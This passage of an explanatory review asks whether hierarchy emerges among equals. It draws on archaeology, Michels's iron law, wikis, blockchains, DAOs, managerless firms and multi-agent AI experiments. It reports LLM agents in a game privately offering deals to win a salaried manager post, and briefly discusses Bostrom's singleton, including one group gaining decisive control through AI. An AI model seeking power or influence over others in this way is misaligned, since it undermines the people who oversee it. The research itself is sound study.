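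Graeber and Wengrow also point to large settlements with no obvious rulers. Around 4000 BC, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements of a thousand or more houses, arranged in rings, where archaeologists have found no palace. This evidence is harder to interpret because estimates of how many people lived there at the same time vary widely, and some archaeologists think that many came only for part of the year. A ruler might also have lived in an ordinary house.

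Carole Crumley, who brought the term heterarchy into archaeology, objected to a single ranking for a different reason. One town may have the main garrison, another the workshops and a third the university, so each ranks first for a different purpose. Archaeologists often rank settlements by size and treat the largest as the seat of power, which can hide these differences.

### Ten thousand years of houses

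Most ancient societies left no records of income or property, but many left houses that can still be measured. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) uses the sizes of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites to estimate differences in wealth over more than 10,000 years. Each site had at least five measured houses from about the same time, and its Gini coefficient measures how unequal their sizes were.

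Suppose a village has ten houses and nine are the same size. The Gini coefficient, with the small-sample correction that Kohler and colleagues use, is 0.23 if the tenth house is four times as large as the others and 0.375 if it is seven times as large. The averages in Kohler and colleagues' sample cover almost the same range.

| Time since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
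|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

The largest increase came about 1,500 years after farming became common, so farming alone did not cause it. Settlements that belonged to no larger system had an average coefficient of about 0.25 even after their inhabitants took up farming. Most of the increase occurred where villages had become part of a system with larger towns. Settlements at the top of such systems had coefficients about 0.10 higher than those at the bottom.

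Kohler and colleagues attribute the rise in inequality mainly to two conditions that became more common as populations grew. Good land became scarce, so poorer households had fewer alternatives if a richer one offered them bad terms. Larger settlements also gave some households better access to trade, tribute and political influence, while weakening the face-to-face ties that had helped keep people equal. Their statistical model, which also includes technology and governance, accounts for about a third of the variation between sites. They leave open whether settlement hierarchies produced inequality or inequality helped produce them.

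The table doesn't follow the same places through time. The last group contains no sites from the Americas, and about half of its sites are in West Asia and Cyprus. The sample consists of data specialists could easily get, and the homes of enslaved people are hard to find. Averages over so many places would also hide a sudden local shift of the kind Bryden and colleagues modelled.

Feinman, Quequezana, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used the same database to measure how closely inequality follows political scale. The number of levels in a polity accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in house-size inequality across all sites, and for 27 per cent at sites with at least 50 measured houses. Inequality also rose only weakly with population. The most unequal sites in polities with three or more levels were much more unequal than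 those in polities with fewer levels, but other sites in these larger polities were still fairly equal.

Regional experts had also scored each polity on whether few or many people shared in its government. On its own, this score explained about as much of the variation as the number of levels did. At sites with at least 50 houses, a score combining the number of levels with the concentration of power explained 42 per cent of the variation. The sample included 29 leading settlements with collective government in polities of three or more levels. Only two of them were more unequal than the trend for autocratic settlements would predict.

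These figures may exaggerate the effect of government, because the experts used architecture as one of their three criteria. A palace can make a polity look autocratic and also raise the inequality of its house sizes. The experts also considered leadership and the economy, but their ratings are not fully independent of house-size inequality.

### Who ruled ancient states

House sizes are evidence of how concentrated wealth was, but a rich family need not govern. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, tried to measure political power more directly. They studied 31 polities, some in more than one period, for a total of 40 cases. They scored each case on an autocracy index, using signs of how concentrated power was and how much ordinary people could take part in government. A walled palace, monuments to a ruler or hereditary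 succession raised the score. Council halls, several independent branches of government and large open plazas lowered it. In Athens, for example, the council had its own building, while the central complex at the Maya city of Tikal contained throne rooms.

Population, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the index, and the number of levels in the civic and ceremonial hierarchy accounted for 17 per cent. The time since farming began in the region accounted for 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Europe, Asia and the Americas had similar average scores. Some polities, including Rome, changed over time.

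The states in the sample ranged from a few thousand people to tens of millions, so the low figure for population isn't simply a result of comparing states of similar size. But with only 40 cases, treated as independent, the true share for population could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. The sample is therefore stronger evidence against a tight link between size and autocracy than against a moderate one.

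These results are compatible with Seshat's, because the autocracy index covers who controls the officials and Seshat's scores do not. A large society may need a command hierarchy to collect taxes or maintain canals, but the people at the top can answer to a council, serve for a limited term or share authority with rivals.

The source of a government's income was a better guide to how concentrated its power was. Reliance on what Feinman and colleagues call external resources, such as mines, war booty, trade routes and the ruler's own estates, accounted for 54 per cent of the variation. A king who owns a silver mine can pay soldiers without his subjects' cooperation, but one who depends on market fees and a share of the harvest needs it, so they can bargain with him. Causation could also run the other way, since a powerful king can seize a mine.

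Some of the study's other strong correlations are less informative. Spectacular ritual accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, but the authors scored it by whether the ruler was the central figure and claimed to be a god. A polity with such a ruler would probably also score higher on autocracy because of its monuments and art. The authors also scored the cases they knew best, and their knowledge of a polity's reputation may have influenced both scores. Neither problem would have strengthened the correlation with population, so the comparison partly favours the other explanations.

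The effect of war on inequality may also depend on how a society is governed. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* compares fortified and unfortified sites in the house-size database. Among less collective societies, fortified sites were more unequal. In Southwest Asia, for instance, the average Gini coefficient was 0.41 at fortified sites and 0.30 at unfortified ones. The need for defence may therefore help a few households get ahead mainly where others cannot hold them to account.

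### From bands to a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) observes that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. He writes that extrapolating this trend "points to the creation of a singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. Bostrom considers it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

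The number of independent political units has fallen over the long run. Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 in 1000 BC, and there are now about 200 states. At a constant rate, that is one halving every 260 years, and it would take roughly 2,000 more years to get from 200 to one. In 1978, Carneiro used a different method and expected a world state by about AD 2300. Because these dates are so far apart, the trend gives little guidance about when, or whether, the last merger will happen. More recently, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

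Villages and kingdoms often merged or conquered one another because they faced outside enemies. Fewer outsiders remain as the units get larger, and the last merger, into a world state, would have no outside enemy to prompt it. Two great powers might also find it safer to deter each other indefinitely than to fight for sole control. A process that reliably turns thousands of units into a few can therefore stop before it reaches one.

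The later steps in Bostrom's sequence also differ in kind from the earlier ones, because states that join an international body form a larger group without necessarily accepting a superior. A nation state can tax its citizens and punish those who refuse to pay. The United Nations has no such power over its members, and five of them can veto Security Council decisions. According to an entry on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, humanity would count as a singleton only if it behaved roughly like one coherent agent.

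Bostrom also gives reasons for his forecast that don't depend on the historical trend. One state or group might gain a decisive lead through artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and prevent everyone else from catching up, or governments might create a singleton deliberately, to avoid arms races or after a catastrophic war. He adds that better surveillance could make a singleton permanent, whereas cryptography might make a strongly centralised one harder to establish. The historical trend adds little to these arguments, since no past society has had such technology or been the only one in the world.

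Even if Bostrom is right, a singleton need not have a dictator. His examples include a democratic world republic, where the inhabitants or their representatives would decide its goals. Such a government would have power over every citizen without giving any one citizen lasting power over the rest. He also counts a moral code that people everywhere adopt and enforce on one another. A singleton whose code forbade anyone to rule would resemble one of Boehm's bands on a world scale.

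## Organisations and networks that were meant to be flat

Many founders have tried to build an organisation that nobody can rule, by giving every member a vote, letting anyone edit the rules or spreading control over thousands of computers. These attempts test the claim that hierarchy arises by default harder than ancient states do, because the people involved wanted to avoid hierarchy. Nearly all of them became concentrated in some way. The concentration matters more if it gave anyone power over the others, and if the others could not take that power back.

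### Michels's iron law

Robert Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions that were committed to democracy, especially Germany's Social Democratic Party. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that their leaders had come to dominate them anyway, and that this would happen in every large organisation. *The Iron Law of Oligarchy*, a blog post on Wikipedia's governance, quotes him: "Leadership is a necessary phenomenon in every form of social life".

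His argument starts with the size of the party. If 1,000 members each spoke for one minute, a meeting would last almost 17 hours, so a large party has to leave most decisions to a few people. Those people learn to negotiate, speak in public and run an office, while the other members don't. They also edit the newspaper, set the agenda and keep the accounts, so members hear mainly the officials' side of any dispute. An official who loses an election may have to go back to a factory, so officials have a strong reason to use these advantages to stay in office. In time they come to care more about preserving the organisation that pays them than about its original goals.

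Michels's account fills a gap in the efficiency models, which explain why a group might want a coordinator but not why the same person should keep the job. He argued that doing the job makes the holder harder to replace. But the sociologist Darcy Leach pointed out in 2005 that he never defined oligarchy precisely or described what would count against his law. If any organisation with leaders is an oligarchy, the law is hard to refute but not very informative.

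The standard counterexample is the International Typographical Union, the union of North American printers, which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting parties competed for its offices, and sitting officers regularly lost. Most of the steps in Michels's argument did not hold there. The opposition had its own leaders and channels of information, so officials had no monopoly on skill or news. Printers were well paid, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without much loss. They also worked odd hours and spent their free time together in clubs, where members learned to run organisations without the officials' help.

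The union still had officers who gave instructions, so it fits the claim that large organisations have a command hierarchy. But for more than half a century its members could and did replace those officers, which shows that the iron law is a tendency with exceptions. Lipset and his colleagues thought the union's circumstances were unusual, and few other unions have had anything like its party system.

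### Hundreds of wikis

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Michels's mechanism should be hard to reproduce there, because the software sets no limit on the number of administrators and appointing another takes little effort. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested the iron law on 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects from video games to the city of Seattle. They took the top 1 per cent of Wikia's wikis by number of contributors, dropped those with damaged records, and followed the rest week by week from as early as 2004 until April 2010.

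Administrators can delete pages, lock them and block other users, so they have real power, though only over the website. Shaw and Hill measured how entrenched administrators were in three ways: how likely a wiki was to appoint a new one in a given week, how much of the editing on policy pages administrators did, and how often they undid the work of experienced contributors. Contributors counted as experienced once they had made at least five edits that nobody had undone, as long as others had undone no more than a quarter of all their edits. This keeps most vandalism and spam out of the figures.

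All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. When the number of people who had ever contributed was twice as large, the odds of a new appointment were about 14 per cent lower (an odds ratio of 0.81 per unit of the natural logarithm). On Seattle's wiki, the number of contributors grew steadily until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

The other two effects are much smaller than Shaw and Hill's percentages suggest. Their coefficients are 0.025 and 0.045, with contributors and edits both on logarithmic scales, so 1 per cent more contributors should go with about 0.025 per cent more policy editing by administrators and 0.045 per cent more undoing of experienced users' work. Shaw and Hill give these increases as 3 and 5 per cent, though they also say that the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week for a typical wiki.

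The 0.81 compares wikis with the same weekly activity, so a larger wiki in this comparison is one where more of the contributors have gone quiet. Growth usually brings more activity too, and activity made appointments more likely. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all doubled, the odds of an appointment would rise by about 10 per cent, based on the coefficients in Shaw and Hill's table. With twice as many contributors, administrators would probably still become a smaller share of the community. The study is good evidence that formal authority isn't shared more widely as a wiki grows, but weaker evidence that those who have it strengthen their control.

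Because the content is free to copy, unhappy contributors can leave and start a rival wiki with all of it, but they can't bring the readers with them.

Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, instead found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy on Wikipedia. Both results can be right, because he looked closely at decision-making in a single wiki, while Shaw and Hill estimated averages over hundreds and noted that some of those wikis seemed robustly democratic.

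### Old rules and old editors

Wikipedia's most central rules have been hard to displace. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) mapped 1,976 pages of policies, guidelines and essays about how editors should behave. It scored each page by how often someone following links at random would land on it. The scores in 2001 correlated at 0.87 with those in 2015. Of the 20 highest-scoring pages in 2015, 11 dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3 per cent of the active editors it would have at its 2007 peak.

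Pages gained incoming links roughly in proportion to the number they already had, much as in preferential attachment. But many old pages remained obscure, so being early wasn't enough to make a page prominent.

Heaberlin and DeDeo call this consistent with the iron law, which seems a stretch, because Michels wrote about leaders and what became entrenched here was a set of rules, such as the one that articles should take a neutral point of view. The rules gained support much as a nest site does in a honeybee swarm, without necessarily giving lasting rank to whoever proposed them. A newcomer can even cite a well-known rule against an editor with ten years' experience. But the people who wrote the rules may have suited them to their own habits, and those who dislike the rules may never join. Heaberlin and DeDeo raise this possibility, and also the possibility that the early rules simply worked.

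### Mining and staking

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so its users don't have to trust a bank or company to keep it. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner earns newly created bitcoins and fees. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the network's computing power.

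This design rewards miners fairly on average, but a small miner's income is very uneven. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, so a miner with a millionth of the computing power would win a block about once in 19 years. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool with 1 per cent of the power finds about 44 blocks a month, give or take 15 per cent, and one with 20 per cent finds about 876, give or take 3 per cent. The steadier income of larger pools attracts more miners.

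*An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the two largest mining pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, had about 43 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power, and the top four had over 65 per cent. Miners form pools to get a steadier income, but this does not explain why four pools are so large, since the gain in steadiness shrinks as a pool grows. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes concentration less to Bitcoin's rules than to the hardware, which an owner can accumulate and reuse. It also warns that one owner can appear as many participants, so counting participants may understate how concentrated control is.

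Bitcoin pool operators usually choose which payments go into a block, and operators who together held more than half the network's computing power could stop payments or reverse recent ones. But the miners own their machines and can switch them to another pool within minutes. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly held more than half the computing power. Miners left, and its operators promised to stay below 40 per cent. Pool operators therefore keep their power over the network only as long as thousands of miners leave their machines in the pool.

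Ethereum, another large blockchain, replaced guessing with staking, in which participants lock up some of its currency as a deposit and take turns adding blocks. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) reports that the largest staking provider, Lido, accounted for 23.4 per cent of all stake in February 2026. Anyone who controlled a third could stop the network from finalising blocks. Lido is below that threshold, and it spreads its customers' stake among many separate operators. Holders of another token vote on how Lido does this.

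### Voting with tokens

Lido is an example of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Everyone who holds a DAO's tokens, rather than a group of appointed managers, can vote on changes to its software and on how to spend its money, usually with one vote per token. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined 48 large DAOs using data from September 2025 in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

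In these organisations, founders and early investors often receive a large share of the tokens, and anyone can buy more, so hierarchy did not arise among equals. The more informative finding is that safeguards meant to protect the vote concentrated voting power further.

An attacker could buy many of a DAO's tokens, vote to empty its treasury and then sell the tokens. To prevent this, some DAOs let people vote only with tokens they have locked up, in some cases for as long as four years. None of the DAOs in the sample that did this had suffered such an attack. But people dislike locking up their money for years, so companies offer to do it for them. The customer gets a substitute token that can be sold at any time and carries a share of the profits, while the company keeps the vote. Pahari and colleagues found that such companies controlled 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve, 57 per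 cent in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer.

This concentration of power is harder to undo than that of a mining pool, because the intermediaries keep their votes when customers leave. A miner who leaves a pool takes their computing power with them, but a customer of one of these intermediaries can't exchange the substitute for the original token and can only sell it, often at a large discount.

Token holders can take back a delegated vote at any time, but delegation still tends to concentrate votes. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that 16 delegates held half the delegated voting power in Uniswap, a currency exchange run as a DAO, and 13 held half in Compound, a lending service. They suspect that a popular website for choosing delegates contributes to this, because by default it lists those with the most votes first.

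Messias and Ide also report Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in all five DAOs whose records they analysed, but the number of accounts needed for a majority is a better guide to who can decide a vote. Thousands of nearly empty accounts will push the Gini coefficient towards 1 however the other votes are split among the large holders. For example, if 100 of a DAO's 10,000 members hold all the votes in equal shares, its Gini coefficient is 0.99, yet winning a vote takes 51 people.

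Token holders can sometimes push back. In 2022 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap with tokens it held. After a public outcry it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. The protest worked because Uniswap requires voters to register publicly. Lido does not require registration, and Pahari and colleagues write that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to guarantee the result of a vote.

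Concentration can also fall over time, contrary to what Michels would have expected. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers Uniswap's votes from September 2020 to April 2022. The largest voter cast 46 per cent of the votes on average, but concentration declined gradually over the period.

### Servers, followers and hubs

Mastodon, a social network that works much like Twitter, has no central owner. It consists of independently run servers that exchange messages. Whoever runs a server can delete any account on it, so each server is a small command hierarchy. Users can move to another server and keep their followers, though not their old posts. Servers can also block one another, and *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026) describes how these blocks reshape the network by cutting the channels between servers. One server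 can isolate another but can't give it orders, so the network as a whole is closer to a heterarchy than to a hierarchy.

Attention can concentrate on a few members of a network without giving them much control. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that a few accounts have gathered very large followings on Bluesky, a newer network that its founders designed to be decentralised, as on Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. These accounts have little power over anyone because a follower can leave with one click.

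Such hubs may be a general feature of networks. In 1999 Barabási and Albert argued that many large networks, including the web, are scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of members with k links is proportional to

k^(−α)

where α is usually between 2 and 3. If α is 3, members with 100 links are a thousandth as common as members with ten. That sounds rare, but in most familiar distributions, such as people's heights, a value ten times the typical one never occurs. Barabási and Albert proposed preferential attachment as the cause.

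In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) checked nearly 1,000 real networks against this formula with strict statistical tests. They found neither direct nor indirect evidence of scale-free structure in 43 per cent of the networks. The evidence was somewhat stronger for some biological and technological networks.

Others replied that the tests were too strict. No member of a network of 1,000 can have 10,000 links, so in any finite network the formula must fail among the members with the most links, even if the network formed exactly as Barabási and Albert described. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) allows for this by drawing smaller samples from each network and checking whether the pattern changes with size as it should, and many networks passed. It also cites work by Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed the formula to fail among members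 with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are definitely not rare.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as scale-free, which has limited bearing on whether hierarchy arises. A network can fail Broido and Clauset's tests and still have large hubs, because other skewed distributions also produce them. Neither side's result shows whether some members command others, because a hub need not direct anyone.

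### Does hierarchy help teams?

Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams and found that teams with more hierarchy did slightly worse. Hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with performance and −0.11 with viability, roughly a team's capacity to go on working together. This is some evidence against the idea that hierarchy keeps returning because it makes teams more effective.

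These effects are very small. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.08 means that a team from the more hierarchical half has a 47 to 48 per cent chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. Hierarchy may not cause even this small difference, since struggling teams may become more hierarchical. The result is more useful as evidence against a large benefit from hierarchy than as evidence of harm.

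The conditions that changed hierarchy's effects don't fit the efficiency models well. Greer and colleagues expected hierarchy to help more when the task was complex or when members depended heavily on one another, but found no support for either. Only ambiguous tasks made it more useful. Hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different skills, where Garicano's model suggests it should help, although his model concerns whole firms, not small teams. It also did more harm when ranks could change, which is a problem for anyone who wants a hierarchy that members can undo. The possibility of moving up or down seems to give people more to fight about. An earlier finding that unstable membership worsened hierarchy's effects was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected a coding error.

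*A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations*, which covers 3,198 teams, finds a positive relationship between team performance and shared leadership, in which several members lead. Sharing leadership may help teams do better, but it still involves leading, and most teams in such research work inside organisations with managers above them.

### Firms without managers

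A few firms have removed managers, or tried to. Valve, an American video game company, told new employees in a handbook that became public in 2012 that nobody there had a boss. The following year Jeri Ellsworth, an engineer Valve had dismissed, said the company had a hidden layer of powerful management and felt like high school. She had reason to be bitter, but the activist Jo Freeman had described the same thing in women's groups in the early 1970s. Freeman wrote that groups without formal leaders ended up with informal ones, usually a circle of friends who talked between meetings. Abolishing titles can therefore make power harder to undo, because members can't vote out leaders they never elected.

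In 1991 the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon replaced its departments with projects that employees could start and join as they liked, but a committee of senior managers kept the right to stop any project. According to the economist Nicolai Foss, the committee did this so often that employees lost faith in the arrangement, and from 1996 the firm restored much of its hierarchy. A company's owners can delegate almost any decision, but they can also take it back, so in this sense most firms without managers still have someone at the top.

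Zappos, an online shoe shop with about 1,500 employees, replaced conventional managers with a system of nested circles and written roles. In 2015 it offered severance pay to anyone who wanted to leave, and by early 2016 about 18 per cent of the staff had accepted, some probably just for the money. The firm later dropped much of the system.

Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing organisation founded in 2006, is the most impressive exception. It employs more than 10,000 people in teams of at most 12 nurses, who divide the work, plan their visits and hire colleagues themselves. The teams can call on coaches, who have no authority over them. This arrangement suits the work because a team in one town rarely needs anything from a team in another, which makes the organisation nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. A car factory could not easily copy the arrangement. Buurtzorg does have a head office and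 a director, but its nurses still make most of the decisions about their own work, even though it has reached a size at which Michels expected officials to run everything.

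## Games and simulated societies of AI agents

AI agents allow a better test of whether hierarchy arises among equals than firms do, because even the flattest firm hires people who differ in skill, savings and ambition. With AI agents, an experimenter can start from exact copies, give them equal resources and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. But the experimenter also writes the rules, and in most of these experiments the rules impose part of the hierarchy.

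### Six programs playing Chicken

The cleanest experiment used no language models. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. The agents played Chicken, a two-player game in which each player chooses "hawk" (insist) or "dove" (yield) and receives a reward that depends on both choices.

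| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each group had six agents, which met in random pairs. An agent knew only its opponent's number. Rachum and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which an agent played hawk. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its aggressiveness towards the other exceeded the other's aggressiveness towards it by more than 0.55.

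They trained 300 groups separately. In the groups they plot, one agent in every pair came to mostly insist and the other to mostly yield. Across all groups they found 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 contained a cycle, so about 93 per cent were strict orders, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected if a coin flip had settled each relationship. Which agent came out on top appears to have been pure luck. If every group had picked one of the 720 possible strict orders at random, we would expect about 245 different ones.

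Rachum and colleagues chose Chicken because they wanted the simplest game that can produce dominance. Its rewards explain why each pair became unequal. Two agents earn 3 points between them when one yields, and nothing when both do. Taking turns would earn just as much and split it evenly, but the agents couldn't do this because they had no memory of the previous round. The rewards don't explain why the 15 relationships in a group formed a ranking. A likely reason is that each agent used one network for all its opponents, so learning to insist against one also made it more likely to insist against others, much like a winner effect.

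Recognition mattered more here than among the simulated animals of Hobson and colleagues. The more of the opponents' numbers Rachum and colleagues randomly replaced with false ones, the more the gaps in aggressiveness shrank.

The hierarchies also survived a change of members. Rachum and colleagues moved two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, which took the numbers of the missing members. After training, the relationships among the four newcomers matched those in the original group with a median fidelity of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The trained agents still insisted against the numbers they used to dominate, so newcomers with those numbers lost points whenever they insisted too. If this only sorted the newcomers into those above both trained agents, those between them and those below both, and chance settled the rest, the expected match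 would be 75 per cent, close to the observed value. A newcomer therefore largely inherited the rank of its number, much as a young hyena inherits its mother's rank.

These agents were trained without any human text, so they can't have copied their ranks from people. The experiment is good evidence that ranks form among identical learners in a game that rewards yielding, but it can't show how common such games are.

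### Choosing whom to consult

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), language-model agents decided how much to listen to one another while they answered questions. Each question came with five passages, and each agent saw only one. In one example, the question was which place a fur trader praised, and only the fifth passage included the place's name, Spearhead. An agent with a different passage had to get the answer from another agent.

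The network starts with four agents, two each of two types, such as a larger and a smaller model. At each of 100 steps, a control program picks pairs of senders and receivers, and half the time it also adds a new agent. (The abstract mentions 100 agents, but the default settings would produce about 54.) The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver, which also sees the sender's role, model name and passage, can refuse. If it accepts, it decides how much text, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to grant. The program then scales these amounts so every step adds the same total.

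Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. If one of two types sends 60 per cent of the communication and receives 40 per cent, its influence is 1.5 and the other type's is 0.67.

When the two types of agent were a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, the stronger one usually gained more influence, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4.1-mini. Proprietary models also did better than open ones. But assigned roles could outweigh ability. Among copies of one Gemini model, agents labelled "Explainer" gained more influence than those labelled "Verifier", and "Proponents" in a debate gained more than "Opponents". Explainers and Proponents usually stayed ahead even when the other role had a stronger model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling, after the barriers that keep qualified people out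 of top jobs.

The receivers may have responded more to the senders' names than to the quality of the help. The names identified which sender was the "mini" model, and the receivers' training data probably described such models as weaker. Hiding the names would show whether stronger agents gain influence through what they write.

The control program supplies part of the concentration too, because the more a type has already communicated, the more often the program picks it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the hierarchy comes jointly from this rule and the agents' choices. Their equations make it possible to separate the two. With the default settings, and agents that treat both types alike, a type with a share s of past communication gets

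0.6s + 0.2

of what the next step adds. A type with 70 per cent would get 62 per cent, so its lead would shrink until the types were equal. If the agents' preferences gave one type an extra four percentage points at every step, its share would settle at 60 per cent instead. The feedback therefore makes an existing preference two and a half times as large, but it doesn't turn early luck into lasting rank between the types, as the Bonabeau model does above its threshold.

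Individual agents also ended up with very unequal numbers of links. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare this distribution with that of a random network, where a few highly connected members would be much less likely. But agents that joined early had more chances to be picked, so a network that grows at random would be a better comparison.

To test whether concentration helps, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. When the influential agents were the more reliable ones, correct answers spread and false claims became rarer. When they were less reliable, false claims spread. The researchers then weakened messages from the influential type to the other type. Accuracy fell gradually where the influential type was more reliable and rose modestly where it was less reliable. Concentration therefore helps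 only if attention goes to the more reliable agents, and in this experiment a job title was enough to direct it to the less reliable ones.

A central position doesn't always bring influence. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared discussions between agents with a classic model in which everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions, so that well-connected members have the most effect on the final view. The agents usually reached consensus, but not the one the averaging model predicted. The result depended much more on the subject and the language model's biases than on the agents' starting opinions. If all the agents already lean the same way, it makes little difference which of them is at the centre.

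### Elections for a manager

In the Hierarchical Game, from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one agent can make another do something, a power that none of the agents described so far had. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. But a contributed token returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns more by keeping its tokens.

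A manager sees what each agent contributed and has ten tokens a round for punishments and ten for rewards. Each punishment token takes three tokens from another agent, and each reward token gives another agent three. In most versions, the agents elect a manager by plurality vote every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The manager has social power because it can penalize free-riding. But the experiment can only show whether agents keep the ruler they have, not whether they would create one, because the game creates the post and the players can't abolish it.

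Elected managers nearly always kept their position. In groups made up of one model family, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections that Seyedin and colleagues report. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. Incumbents won without agreement among the agents that they should stay, because votes were spread over several candidates. An incumbent can win with two votes out of five if the other three go to different challengers. A run-off between the top two candidates would show how much of the incumbents' success comes from the voting rule.

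In groups of one family, every challenger was a copy of the manager, so the voters had little to gain from replacing it. This is a simpler explanation for those groups than Michels's iron law, which the pattern resembles. The changes of manager in mixed groups don't look like revolts against a bad manager either, because Claude's and Grok's groups earned the most when each model managed copies of itself. The sample is also small. A game can have at most four elections, so the 27 elections could come from as few as seven games. Managers who stayed "indefinitely", as the abstract puts it, can't have stayed for more than 20 rounds.

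A permanent manager wasn't noticeably better for the group. Seyedin and colleagues also ran versions with a permanent manager and versions in which the job rotated every round. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 302 tokens under a permanent manager, 299 under a rotating one and 295 under an elected one, which is roughly what one would expect if these managers were as interchangeable as Radner's.

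Paying the manager five extra tokens a round led more agents to campaign for the job in private. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok started making offers at rates between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o never did. These counts may include messages that had nothing to do with votes, since one of the published offers, from Qwen, only proposes that both agents contribute ten tokens. Even so, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to agents competing for power, and it happened after the researchers had attached a reward to the manager's job and told the agents to maximise their own earnings.

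Seyedin and colleagues also conclude that managers turn free-riders into contributors, and say that Grok became fully cooperative "once a manager can punish it". Their data don't support that, because the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the comparison groups could not. The table shows how often agents contributed anything. Two experiments gave different results for Grok with neither messages nor a manager.

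| Model | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% and 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the agents talk. Managers made a clearer difference in mixed groups, where all the agents could send messages. With an elected manager, agents contributed in at least 99 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate fell to between 80.5 and 90 per cent in the five mixes that included Qwen, but stayed at 99.5 per cent in the mix without Qwen. A manager was useful where the group had a persistent free-rider. In six further pairings, one model managed four copies of another. The records show no punishments or rewards from these managers, yet agents contributed at least 91 per cent of the time.

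Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition between two and five times and report no measure of variation, so small differences mean little. They describe the six models as the strongest available from each company in June 2026, but one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes a related experiment with groups of eight or 20 agents that had no leader, a fixed leader or an elected one. The leader is again part of the design, so the experiment can test what leaders do but not whether they would emerge on their own.

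### Agreement without a leader

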